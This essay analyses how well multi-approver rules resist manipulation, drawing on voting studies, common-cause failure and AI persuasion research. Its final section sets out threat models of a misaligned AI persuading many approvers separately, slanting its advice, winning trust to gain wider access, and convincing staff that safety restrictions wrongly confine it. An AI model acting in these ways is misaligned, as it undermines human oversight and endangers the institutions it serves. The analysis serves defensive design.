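| Persuaded members on a board of nine | Wrong decision, public votes in turn | Wrong decision, secret independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 35% |

A respected chair has even more influence. Suppose the other members know that the chair is right 90% of the time and that each of them is right 70% of the time. If she speaks first, a member who privately disagrees should still put the chance that she is right at about 79%, so everyone will follow her. If she is honest, the board will be wrong only 10% of the time, about as often as nine ordinary members voting secretly, but anyone who persuades her will also have persuaded the rest of the board.

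A secret ballot limits how far a persuaded member can influence colleagues during the meeting, but it can't undo earlier persuasion. With three persuaded members, the chance of a wrong decision would be 58% even if the ballot were secret.

### Voting at the same time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a rare real-world test of voting procedures. It asks panels of outside experts whether to recommend new drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn. Members now all vote at once and explain their votes afterward.

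*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used this change to estimate how much earlier votes had influenced later ones. About half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only 9% of the votes cast in turn were cast this way. Temporary members were more likely to follow earlier votes than permanent ones. Cascades therefore seem to be a real but limited problem among experts who have spent a day discussing the evidence.

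In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou examined transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the change to 26% after it. After allowing for differences in the products and panels, they estimated a smaller drop, to 32%.

Chan and Markou attribute more than half of the drop to broader discussion before the vote. Members covered more topics, spoke for more equal amounts of time and put more of their questions to each other. They suggest that members who can't wait to see how others vote have more reason to find out what their colleagues know. If so, simultaneous voting helps bring out neglected facts as well as prevent cascades.

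Decisions may also have improved. Companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs that panels had recommended and the FDA had approved under the old system, and 5 of 145 under the new one. The share that later received a new warning about serious risks fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. The panels recommended slightly more drugs than before, so more rejections don't explain these declines. But 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out chance, and the counts don't allow for newer drugs having had less time to cause problems. All the panels also switched systems at about the same time, so there was no comparison group.

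Simultaneous voting does not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. A simple cascade would predict the opposite, with later speakers joining the majority. The result still suggests that a chair should collect votes before the final round of comments, as well as hiding members' votes from each other.

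The FDA's ballots are simultaneous but not secret, a distinction Urfalino and Costa (2010) also make in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*. Permanent secrecy would protect members from an angry boss, but it might encourage the reduced effort that Cymek found when people expected no individual feedback. An institution can avoid much of this conflict by hiding each vote until everyone has voted, then recording who voted which way. It could also mix in test requests with known faults and privately tell each approver how many they caught.

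### Juniors first, assigned critics and separate briefings

Having junior members speak first is an old way to stop them from simply agreeing with their superiors, and the Talmud prescribes it for judges in capital cases. Speaking in this order would reduce the influence of a chair who has been persuaded, but the juniors could still start a cascade among themselves. In the nine-member example, if the eight ordinary members vote publicly before the chair, the board is again wrong about 25% of the time.

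There is little direct evidence that speaking in order of rank, with the most junior first, improves decisions. The Black Hawk case shows one way this rule can fail, since the captain spoke first and the lieutenant colonel did not correct him. Simultaneous votes seem better where a committee can use them, though the rule may still help in the discussion that follows.

The evidence for assigning someone to argue against a proposal is mixed. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups with an assigned critic made better recommendations on a business problem than groups that sought agreement. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree. Colleagues can dismiss an assigned critic's objections as part of the role, and the critic may stop objecting once the duty seems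 done.

An assigned critic is probably more useful with a specific job, such as phoning the supplier or reading the code without the author's explanation, because the critic can then learn something the others don't know. A committee should also protect a member who genuinely objects, for example by letting that person write to someone above the chair about the objection.

Separate briefings are meant to keep one person's account from shaping everyone's judgment. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy had his advisers work in separate groups and stayed away from some of their meetings. The result was much better than at the Bay of Pigs, but the two cases differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence that the procedure helped.

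The experiments on divided information suggest that giving each member different facts may make the group do worse unless members share those facts in discussion. Members can reduce this risk by writing down what they know, including anything that counts against the request, before they hear anyone else's opinion. The chair can then go through every list before asking for a decision.

For two approvers, the equivalent is for the second to check the original documents before seeing the first's answer. This is hard to sustain. Nurses in the hospital study almost never did it, even where policy required a double-check. Software could help by hiding the first approver's decision and comments until the second has entered their own judgment.

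Approvers who are briefed separately also need separate sources. Kennedy's advisers could each have studied the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion plan alone and still believed that the invaders could escape to the mountains, because they all relied on the CIA for their information.

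## How much protection does each extra approver add?

Loafing, primed checks and cascades all make approvers more likely to fail together, and we can use simple probability to calculate how much protection this removes. A second approver can make a harmful approval a hundred times rarer or hardly reduce the risk, depending on how often both approvers are wrong about the same request.

### If mistakes are independent

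Suppose each approver wrongly consents to a harmful request with probability p, and one approver's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability that k approvers all consent is then

P(all k consent) = pᵏ.

If each approver independently lets through 1 harmful request in 100, requiring two approvers lets through 1 in 10,000, and requiring three lets through 1 in a million.

This formula assumes that everyone asked must agree. If any two of five approvers are enough, an attacker who can approach all five has more chances. To find the risk, subtract the chance that nobody consents and the chance that exactly one person does:

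P(at least 2 of 5 consent) = 1 – (1 – p)⁵ – 5p(1 – p)⁴.

With p = 0.01, this is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the risk when there are only two approvers and both must agree. Drift's security council used a two-of-five rule. Adding eligible approvers without raising the number required makes a rule easier to staff but weaker against manipulation.

### When mistakes are correlated

Statisticians measure how closely two approvers' mistakes go together with a correlation, r. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both approvers always make the same ones. For two approvers with the same error rate,

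P(both consent) = p² + r p(1 – p).

The first term is the independent case, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the total is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.0011, so even this low correlation makes the risk eleven times the independent figure. Once the first approver has made the mistake, the second's chance of making it rises from 1% to about 11%. Adding the second approver therefore makes a harmful approval about nine times rarer, rather than the hundred times rarer it would be if mistakes were independent.

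Research on forecasting gives a rough idea of how large correlations can be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three AI models from different companies on 568 questions whose answers were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. These figures describe errors in probability estimates, so they may not carry over to yes-or-no approvals. If they did, two human approvers with r = 0.3 would both let through about 1 harmful request in 330, and two AI approvers with r = 0.77 would both let through about 1 in 130. The models Spiro tested are now old, but an institution shouldn't assume that reviewers from different AI companies make different mistakes.

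The correlation between two approvers isn't enough to work out the risk for five. That depends on why their mistakes coincide.

### One strong argument

Approvers can make the same mistake simply because some arguments are more persuasive than others. Suppose 99% of arguments for harmful requests are weak and persuade each approver with probability 0.001, while the other 1% are strong and persuade each with probability 0.9. The approvers judge each argument separately, without talking to each other.

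One approver then consents to a harmful request about 1% of the time:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01.

An institution that looked only at individual error rates would see the same 1% as before. But two approvers both consent 0.81% of the time, and five all consent 0.59% of the time:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² ≈ 0.0081

0.99 × 0.001⁵ + 0.01 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0059.

Approvers after the second add little protection because the second already stops nearly all the weak arguments that got past the first. Almost all the remaining arguments are strong, and each further approver stops only a tenth of those. It would take 44 approvers to bring the risk below 1 in 10,000, whereas two could achieve this if they were independent.

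An approver who checks something different can add far more protection than another ordinary approver. Suppose a second approver telephones the supplier, so the strong arguments persuade her only 10% of the time. She and one ordinary approver would both consent about 0.09% of the time. It would take 23 ordinary approvers to get the risk that low.

These percentages also assume that attackers use strong arguments only as often as people did in the past. An attacker who finds a strong argument will use it every time, and then five approvers all consent 59% of the time, a hundred times the average risk. Finding one may not be hard, since 300 arguments drawn at random have a 95% chance of including at least one strong one. The attacker still has to recognize it, but could test arguments on people outside the institution, or on an AI model imitating the approvers, and the institution would have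 no record of the failed attempts.

Past error rates are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Counting how often both approvers wrongly consent to the same request would help somewhat. In 10,000 tests with harmful requests, two independent approvers would both consent about once, while two approvers in the mixed case would do so about 81 times. But the tests would have to include arguments as good as an attacker's, so an institution should ask skilled people to look for arguments that persuade approvers.

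### Common causes in machines

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a backup part is useful only if it survives whatever broke the first. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives two examples. In 1982 volcanic ash clogged and stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines and landed safely. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. An identical backup took over, hit the same error and shut down milliseconds later, and the rocket broke apart.

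The ash resembles a false report that reaches every approver. The Ariane computers are closer to two approvers with the same training who hear the same argument.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures where one part causes another to fail from those where something external affects both. Similarly, one approver's mistake can lead to another's, or a persuasive message sent to both can mislead each of them separately.

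The simplest engineering model of common-cause failure is the beta-factor model. It assigns a share β of each part's failures to causes that disable every copy, and treats the rest as independent. For k identical parts, the chance that all fail is approximately

P(all k fail) ≈ βp + [(1 – β)p]ᵏ.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, two parts fail together about 1.08 times in 1,000 and five about 1.00 times in 1,000. Adding more identical parts cannot reduce the probability below βp, the chance of a common-cause failure.

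Nuclear engineers estimate such shares from operating records. For a pair of parts, the "alpha factor" is the proportion of failure events that affect both. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an alpha factor of about 1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. The factor is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris, and 1.9% when it is human, such as poor maintenance. US plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and about 3 a year in 2017–2020, so even this industry has few recent events to estimate from. There seems to be no comparable record of approvers' shared mistakes.

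Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, say that redundant parts rarely fail independently but that adding one generally still lowers the risk. But Matthew Bunn notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that it is harder to protect a site from intelligent attackers than from random hazards, because attackers may think of something the site's designers did not. A beta factor estimated from ordinary accidents could therefore be much too low for a deliberate campaign.

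### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other or facing an attacker. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. They expected the teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

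Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

In 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. Independent mistakes would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed. The programs that failed together often came from different universities, so shared teachers don't explain the result.

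About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Similarly, the harmful requests that get past an initial screening may be the ones most likely to fool the next approver too.

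*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their mistakes were independent. Taking the majority answer from three programs still cut the average number of failures per million cases by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131. The formula for independent mistakes predicts an average below one.

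### Do larger groups get closer to the truth?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for large groups in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, that its members judge independently, and that each has the same chance, above one-half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the group's chance of being right rises with its size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, as on the nine-member board described earlier, enlarging the board to 25 raises its chance of being right from 90% to 98%.

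Group members who rely on the same evidence aren't independent, even if they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a later theorem in which a large group can be only about as reliable as the evidence its members share.

Suppose the evidence is clear in five cases out of six, and each member is right 80% of the time in those cases. In the sixth, the evidence is misleading and each member is right only 20% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of 9 is now right 82% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 83% of the time, and no larger group exceeds 83.3%. When the evidence is misleading, a majority of 9 is wrong 98% of the time, compared with 80% for one person. Adding members therefore does not protect against an attacker who controls the evidence.

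AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Giving weaker models an equal vote may also have lowered the majority's score.

For groups that average numerical estimates, statisticians can convert correlation into an effective number of independent members:

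effective number = n / [1 + (n – 1)r].

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty such answers equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so answers from thirty different models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The models were small and were making rough numerical estimates, and the formula for these equivalents doesn't give the risk that every approver consents. Still, the result shows that an institution might gain little by asking the same AI reviewer thirty times.

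### Can more guards make a site less secure?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains common-cause failure with aircraft engines. A second engine makes a total loss of power less likely, but it also makes a fire more likely, and a fire in either engine could destroy the plane. Similarly, each added guard might secretly work for the attackers. If 1% of guards do, the chance of having at least one such insider is about 5% with 5 guards and 18% with 20.

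Whether an extra approver adds risk depends on what that person can do alone. A corrupt extra required approver can't authorize anything without the others, so adding one doesn't make approval easier. But the new approver may also gain access to secret files or to the system that counts approvals, and could use that access to do harm alone.

Sagan's other concerns are shirking and overconfidence. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) suggests that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Overconfidence means taking greater risks because a safeguard is in place. For example, a company might allow a more dangerous operation because five people must sign off on it, even if none of them can judge it.

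Bunn replied that Sagan had shown why guard numbers need careful thought, but not that more guards would do no good. A larger force can defend itself better against an insider. If one of five guards joins three attackers, the others are in serious trouble, but a single traitor among 20 should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

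Bunn also showed how much Sagan's result for shirking depends on the assumed drop in each guard's effectiveness as guards are added. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from each guard's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard multiplies individual effectiveness by a number such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

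| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the sixth guard makes the whole force useless, while under Bunn's it makes almost no difference. Neither had data to settle the question, so Bunn proposed measuring how forces of different sizes performed in mock attacks. Sagan recalled in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a discussion at Stanford, that the exchange had made both of them realize how little good empirical work existed on insiders.

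Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation in which managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. When they hired more guards than they could supervise, attackers infiltrated the force. Security improved at first, then fell, and the managers responded by hiring more guards. Shirking alone wasted effort without reducing security, but it made infiltration worse by increasing the need to hire. Overconfidence alone didn't reduce security either, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. Expanding supervision along with the guard force largely prevented the decline.

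These results depend heavily on Ghaffarzadegan's modeling assumptions. The chance of infiltration rises tenfold when the shortfall in supervision grows from 10% to 20%, which helps explain why security falls so sharply. Shirking can't reduce a guard's effectiveness below 55% of normal, so it could never cause the collapse in Sagan's example. The simulation shows that extra guards can reduce security under plausible conditions, but it can't show how often this happens.

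Bunn also warned that institutions that expand in a hurry may overwork existing staff, hire less carefully or cut training. A company that suddenly requires five signatures may likewise end up asking people who are too tired to read the request or don't understand it.

### The price in refused requests

Extra approvers also block good requests. Suppose each approver passes a sound request 95% of the time, and their mistaken refusals are independent. Two required approvers both pass it 90% of the time, and five all pass it only 77% of the time:

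0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Out of 1,000 sound requests, one approver would wrongly refuse about 50, and a rule requiring five approvals would block about 226. Fewer will be blocked if approvers tend to refuse the same sound requests, but those approvers may also accept the same harmful ones.

A quorum can reduce the number of wrongly refused requests. The table compares several rules, assuming the attacker can approach every eligible approver. In the mixed case, 1% of arguments are strong.

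| Rule | Harmful requests approved, independent mistakes | Harmful requests approved, mixed case | Sound requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 95% |
| Both of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 123 | 90% |
| Any three of five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 101 | 99.9% |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 169 | 77% |

If approvers make mistakes independently, a three-of-five rule stops more harmful requests than a two-person rule and also passes more sound ones. In the mixed case, however, it is hardly safer than a single approver, because a strong argument will nearly always persuade at least three of the five.

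Whether a second approver is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and each wrongful refusal costs $100 in delay. If mistakes are independent, adding a second approver pays for itself when a harmful approval would cost more than about $4.8 million. In the mixed case the threshold is about $25 million, because the institution pays for the same number of wrongful refusals but gets much less protection. Neither figure includes the second approver's time. A nuclear force would easily accept these costs, but a software team approving small changes probably wouldn't.

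Refusals can also weaken the rule. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers will defeat a security measure that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. If an approver misunderstands a sound request and refuses it, the engineer may ask someone else to sign or use the emergency override. If colleagues come to treat this as normal, a manipulated insider can do the same without attracting attention.

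## Can an AI system sway many approvers at once?

In text conversations, today's AI systems change people's minds more effectively than expert human persuaders, and one system can hold a separate conversation with every approver in an institution. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI system could persuade trained approvers to authorize a grave, irreversible act. The experiments so far measured ordinary people's opinions and small donations, so applying their results to a launch crew or a bank's wire room requires some care.

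### How persuasion differs from collusion

Colluding insiders have to reach an agreement, and they usually have to share money or keep a secret. An AI system that persuades five approvers separately doesn't need them to do any of this. The approvers don't have to know about one another's conversations with it, and each may believe that the decision is their own. If an investigator later asked why they had all approved, they would answer sincerely, and their similar answers might look like evidence that the decision was sound.

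*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that convinces employees it deserves moral consideration and that safety restrictions wrongly deny it freedom. Those employees might then campaign against the restrictions in good faith.

Controls designed to prevent collusion do little when an AI system sways many approvers at once. There is no bribe to report, and choosing approvers at random doesn't help if the AI system has already made its case to everyone who could be chosen. The attacker's main risk is that someone who rejects the argument will report it.

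### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the average shift toward the persuader's position, relative to the control group.

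| Persuader | Shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their results did not improve significantly.

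The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An approver with a queue of requests would struggle to check 37 claims about each one.

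In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The participants were online volunteers with little to lose, and an approver considering a dangerous request would probably start much further from consent. A 13-point shift would move someone from 20 to 33 on the scale, which is still a refusal. But the average shift doesn't show how many people changed sides. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders.

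Suppose, for illustration, that approvers were persuaded this often and decided independently. An AI would persuade both of two approvers 23% of the time, while a human who succeeded with one approver 30% of the time would persuade both only 9% of the time. If three of five approvers had to agree, the AI would succeed 46% of the time and the human 16%. Trained staff are probably much harder to persuade, but the calculation shows why a modest relative advantage with one person grows when several must agree.

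Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they found no remaining effect on donations. This fading matters a great deal for an election held the following year, but it is less reassuring for an approval, because the approver has to stay persuaded only until the action takes effect.

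### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Covert persuasion was far weaker than open persuasion in a field experiment later the same year. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

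Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes receiving a message, which a voter can avoid by closing the window, from accepting it.

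Approvers don't have that protection, since their job is to read the request and the case for it. Reviewing a particular request is therefore more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of covert argument. The covert result is more relevant to a slow campaign to change what staff think about, say, safety checks in general, and it is reassuring about that kind of campaign. But an economic policy may rarely come up when someone is using a chatbot for other things, whereas an engineer might discuss the same safety check with an AI assistant every day.

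### When everyone consults the same model

An AI system may be able to sway several approvers without approaching them if they already come to it for advice. Suppose an engineer asks a model to assess the risks of removing a safety check and attaches its analysis to the approval request. Two careful approvers each ask the same model to look for flaws. If the model leaves out the same danger all three times, the institution will have a record of three separate reviews that all missed it.

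Many people already consult the same AI systems. The US military has its GenAI.mil service, and hundreds of millions of people worldwide talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. When an employer provides one assistant to everyone, the requester and the approvers will tend to use it.

Suppose two approvers consult the same model, which wrongly clears 1 harmful request in 100. Each approver independently follows its advice half the time and otherwise catches the problem. Both would then approve 1 harmful request in 400 (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5). If each used a different model with the same error rate, and the models' mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 1 in 40,000.

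A slanted analysis does not have to look like persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI instructed only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points out of 100. The study detected no difference between this effect and that of an AI instructed to persuade. The facts in that study pointed toward the truth, but an adviser can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

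An AI can also persuade people with outright falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory. Instructing it to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it, so an approver's good opinion of an adviser is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

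People can consult a model without adopting its mistakes. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved toward what AI models would have predicted, but movement toward the correct answer explained this, and he found no clear additional influence from the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its forecasters were also unusually skilled and did much better than the models. An approver who has learned that an assistant is usually right has more reason to rely on it than these forecasters did.

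### Would a model from another company help?

Two approvers could use models from different companies, but those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

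Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. After they allowed for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about 7 percentage points on one set and 2 on the other. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes. But in a yes-or-no approval, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so an institution needs to know how often both are wrong about the same request.

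*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often copies of one model are wrong together, using tasks in which three observers had to work out something about a teammate. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong about a teammate 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong only 11% of the time, but its copies shared most of their mistakes, and all three were wrong together 9% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have been wrong only 0.15% of the time.

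Panels of AI judges have a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would have. All nine were wrong together on about 5% of the items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test.

Using a different model still helps. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports fewer shared failures in all six comparisons where researchers replaced one copy of a model with a different model. Whether the replacement came from the same company or another made no consistent difference, though the test included only one replacement of each kind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' mistakes had been independent. It adds that companies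 train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models.

In the example with two approvers, suppose the second approver's model shares half of the first model's mistakes and is otherwise just as accurate. Both approvers will then consent to about 1 harmful request in 800 instead of 1 in 400. That improvement is worth having, but the rate is still much higher than 1 in 40,000.

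The benefit could be much larger if a model deliberately slants its advice. If both approvers consulted that model and each followed its advice half the time, both would approve 1 harmful request in 4. If one of them instead used an honest model that missed 1 harmful request in 100, the figure would fall to 1 in 400. This assumes the honest model is no more likely than usual to miss the problem, but a capable attacker would choose a problem that is hard to spot.

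Using a model from a second company offers less protection if the attacker controls the evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can fail together when they evaluate the same material. If both approvers paste the engineer's summary into their models, neither model will receive the test results that the summary omits.

The second model may also judge the first model's output too favorably. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right or wrong. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An approver's assistant might therefore overrate a case written by a similar model.

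### Would trained approvers resist?

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research group FAR.AI, surveyed eight researchers. They disagreed widely about how effective persuasion by a misaligned AI would be, but on average they estimated that it would raise the chance of a harmful decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points.

Approvers may resist persuasion partly because they know their own systems. A missile officer knows more about launch procedures than most survey volunteers know about UK policy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed people. Knowledge reduced the lead only a little, but familiarity with a political issue is a poor proxy for years of professional training.

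High stakes plausibly make approvers more careful too, because someone who could start a war or lose $1 billion has a strong reason to ask for another opinion, unlike a survey participant who loses nothing by agreeing. None of these experiments tested this with anything close to such stakes. The executives who approved the Bybit theft did not check the full details, even though a great deal of money was at risk.

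Suspicion has better experimental support. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on all 60 policy issues tested, while labeling it as AI did little. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief AI literacy intervention also helped. These results suggest that training could protect approvers against an obvious attempt at persuasion. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that staff regard as a neutral tool, because nobody will have warned them that it has an aim.

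Approvers may also hear opposing arguments. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. For an irreversible action, the correction has to arrive before the approval takes effect and come from someone who didn't rely on the same analysis.

Monitoring could help if the monitor has enough information. In preliminary tests by Levy and colleagues, AI judges were generally good at spotting a manipulative argument about a factual question when they could see the source documents, but not when they lacked them. A monitor that reads only the conversation between an approver and an assistant may therefore miss a slanted summary.

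Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the impressive experimental results on AI persuasion have not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks it will remain difficult to get people's attention and change established views. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a modest saving for a political campaign, but an attacker targeting an institution's approvers pays nothing to reach them, because the approval process delivers the message.

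The main counterargument is that approvers may trust an AI system they have worked with for months. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a system that first makes itself useful to safety researchers, then asks for wider access to help more. When the researchers hesitate, it points to its good record. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no such record and still persuaded people within 15 minutes. A trusted assistant might be more persuasive, although a long working relationship also gives staff more chances to notice its faults.

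The same assistant could learn what each approver cares about, then emphasize lives saved to one and missed deadlines to another. Dassanayake and colleagues expect this to make manipulation more effective, but the evidence is weak so far. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and backgrounds did little to make them more persuasive, while adding more facts helped. Months of work conversations would reveal more than a short questionnaire, so the effect could still be larger inside an institution. The study does suggest that a single well-informed argument may be enough for most approvers, which would make the campaign simpler.

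People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. An approver's job depends on arguing back, though approvers with strong professional views might behave differently from these participants.

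Time pressure would make all of this worse. An approver with ten minutes can't check dozens of claims and may instead rely on the impression that the case is thorough.

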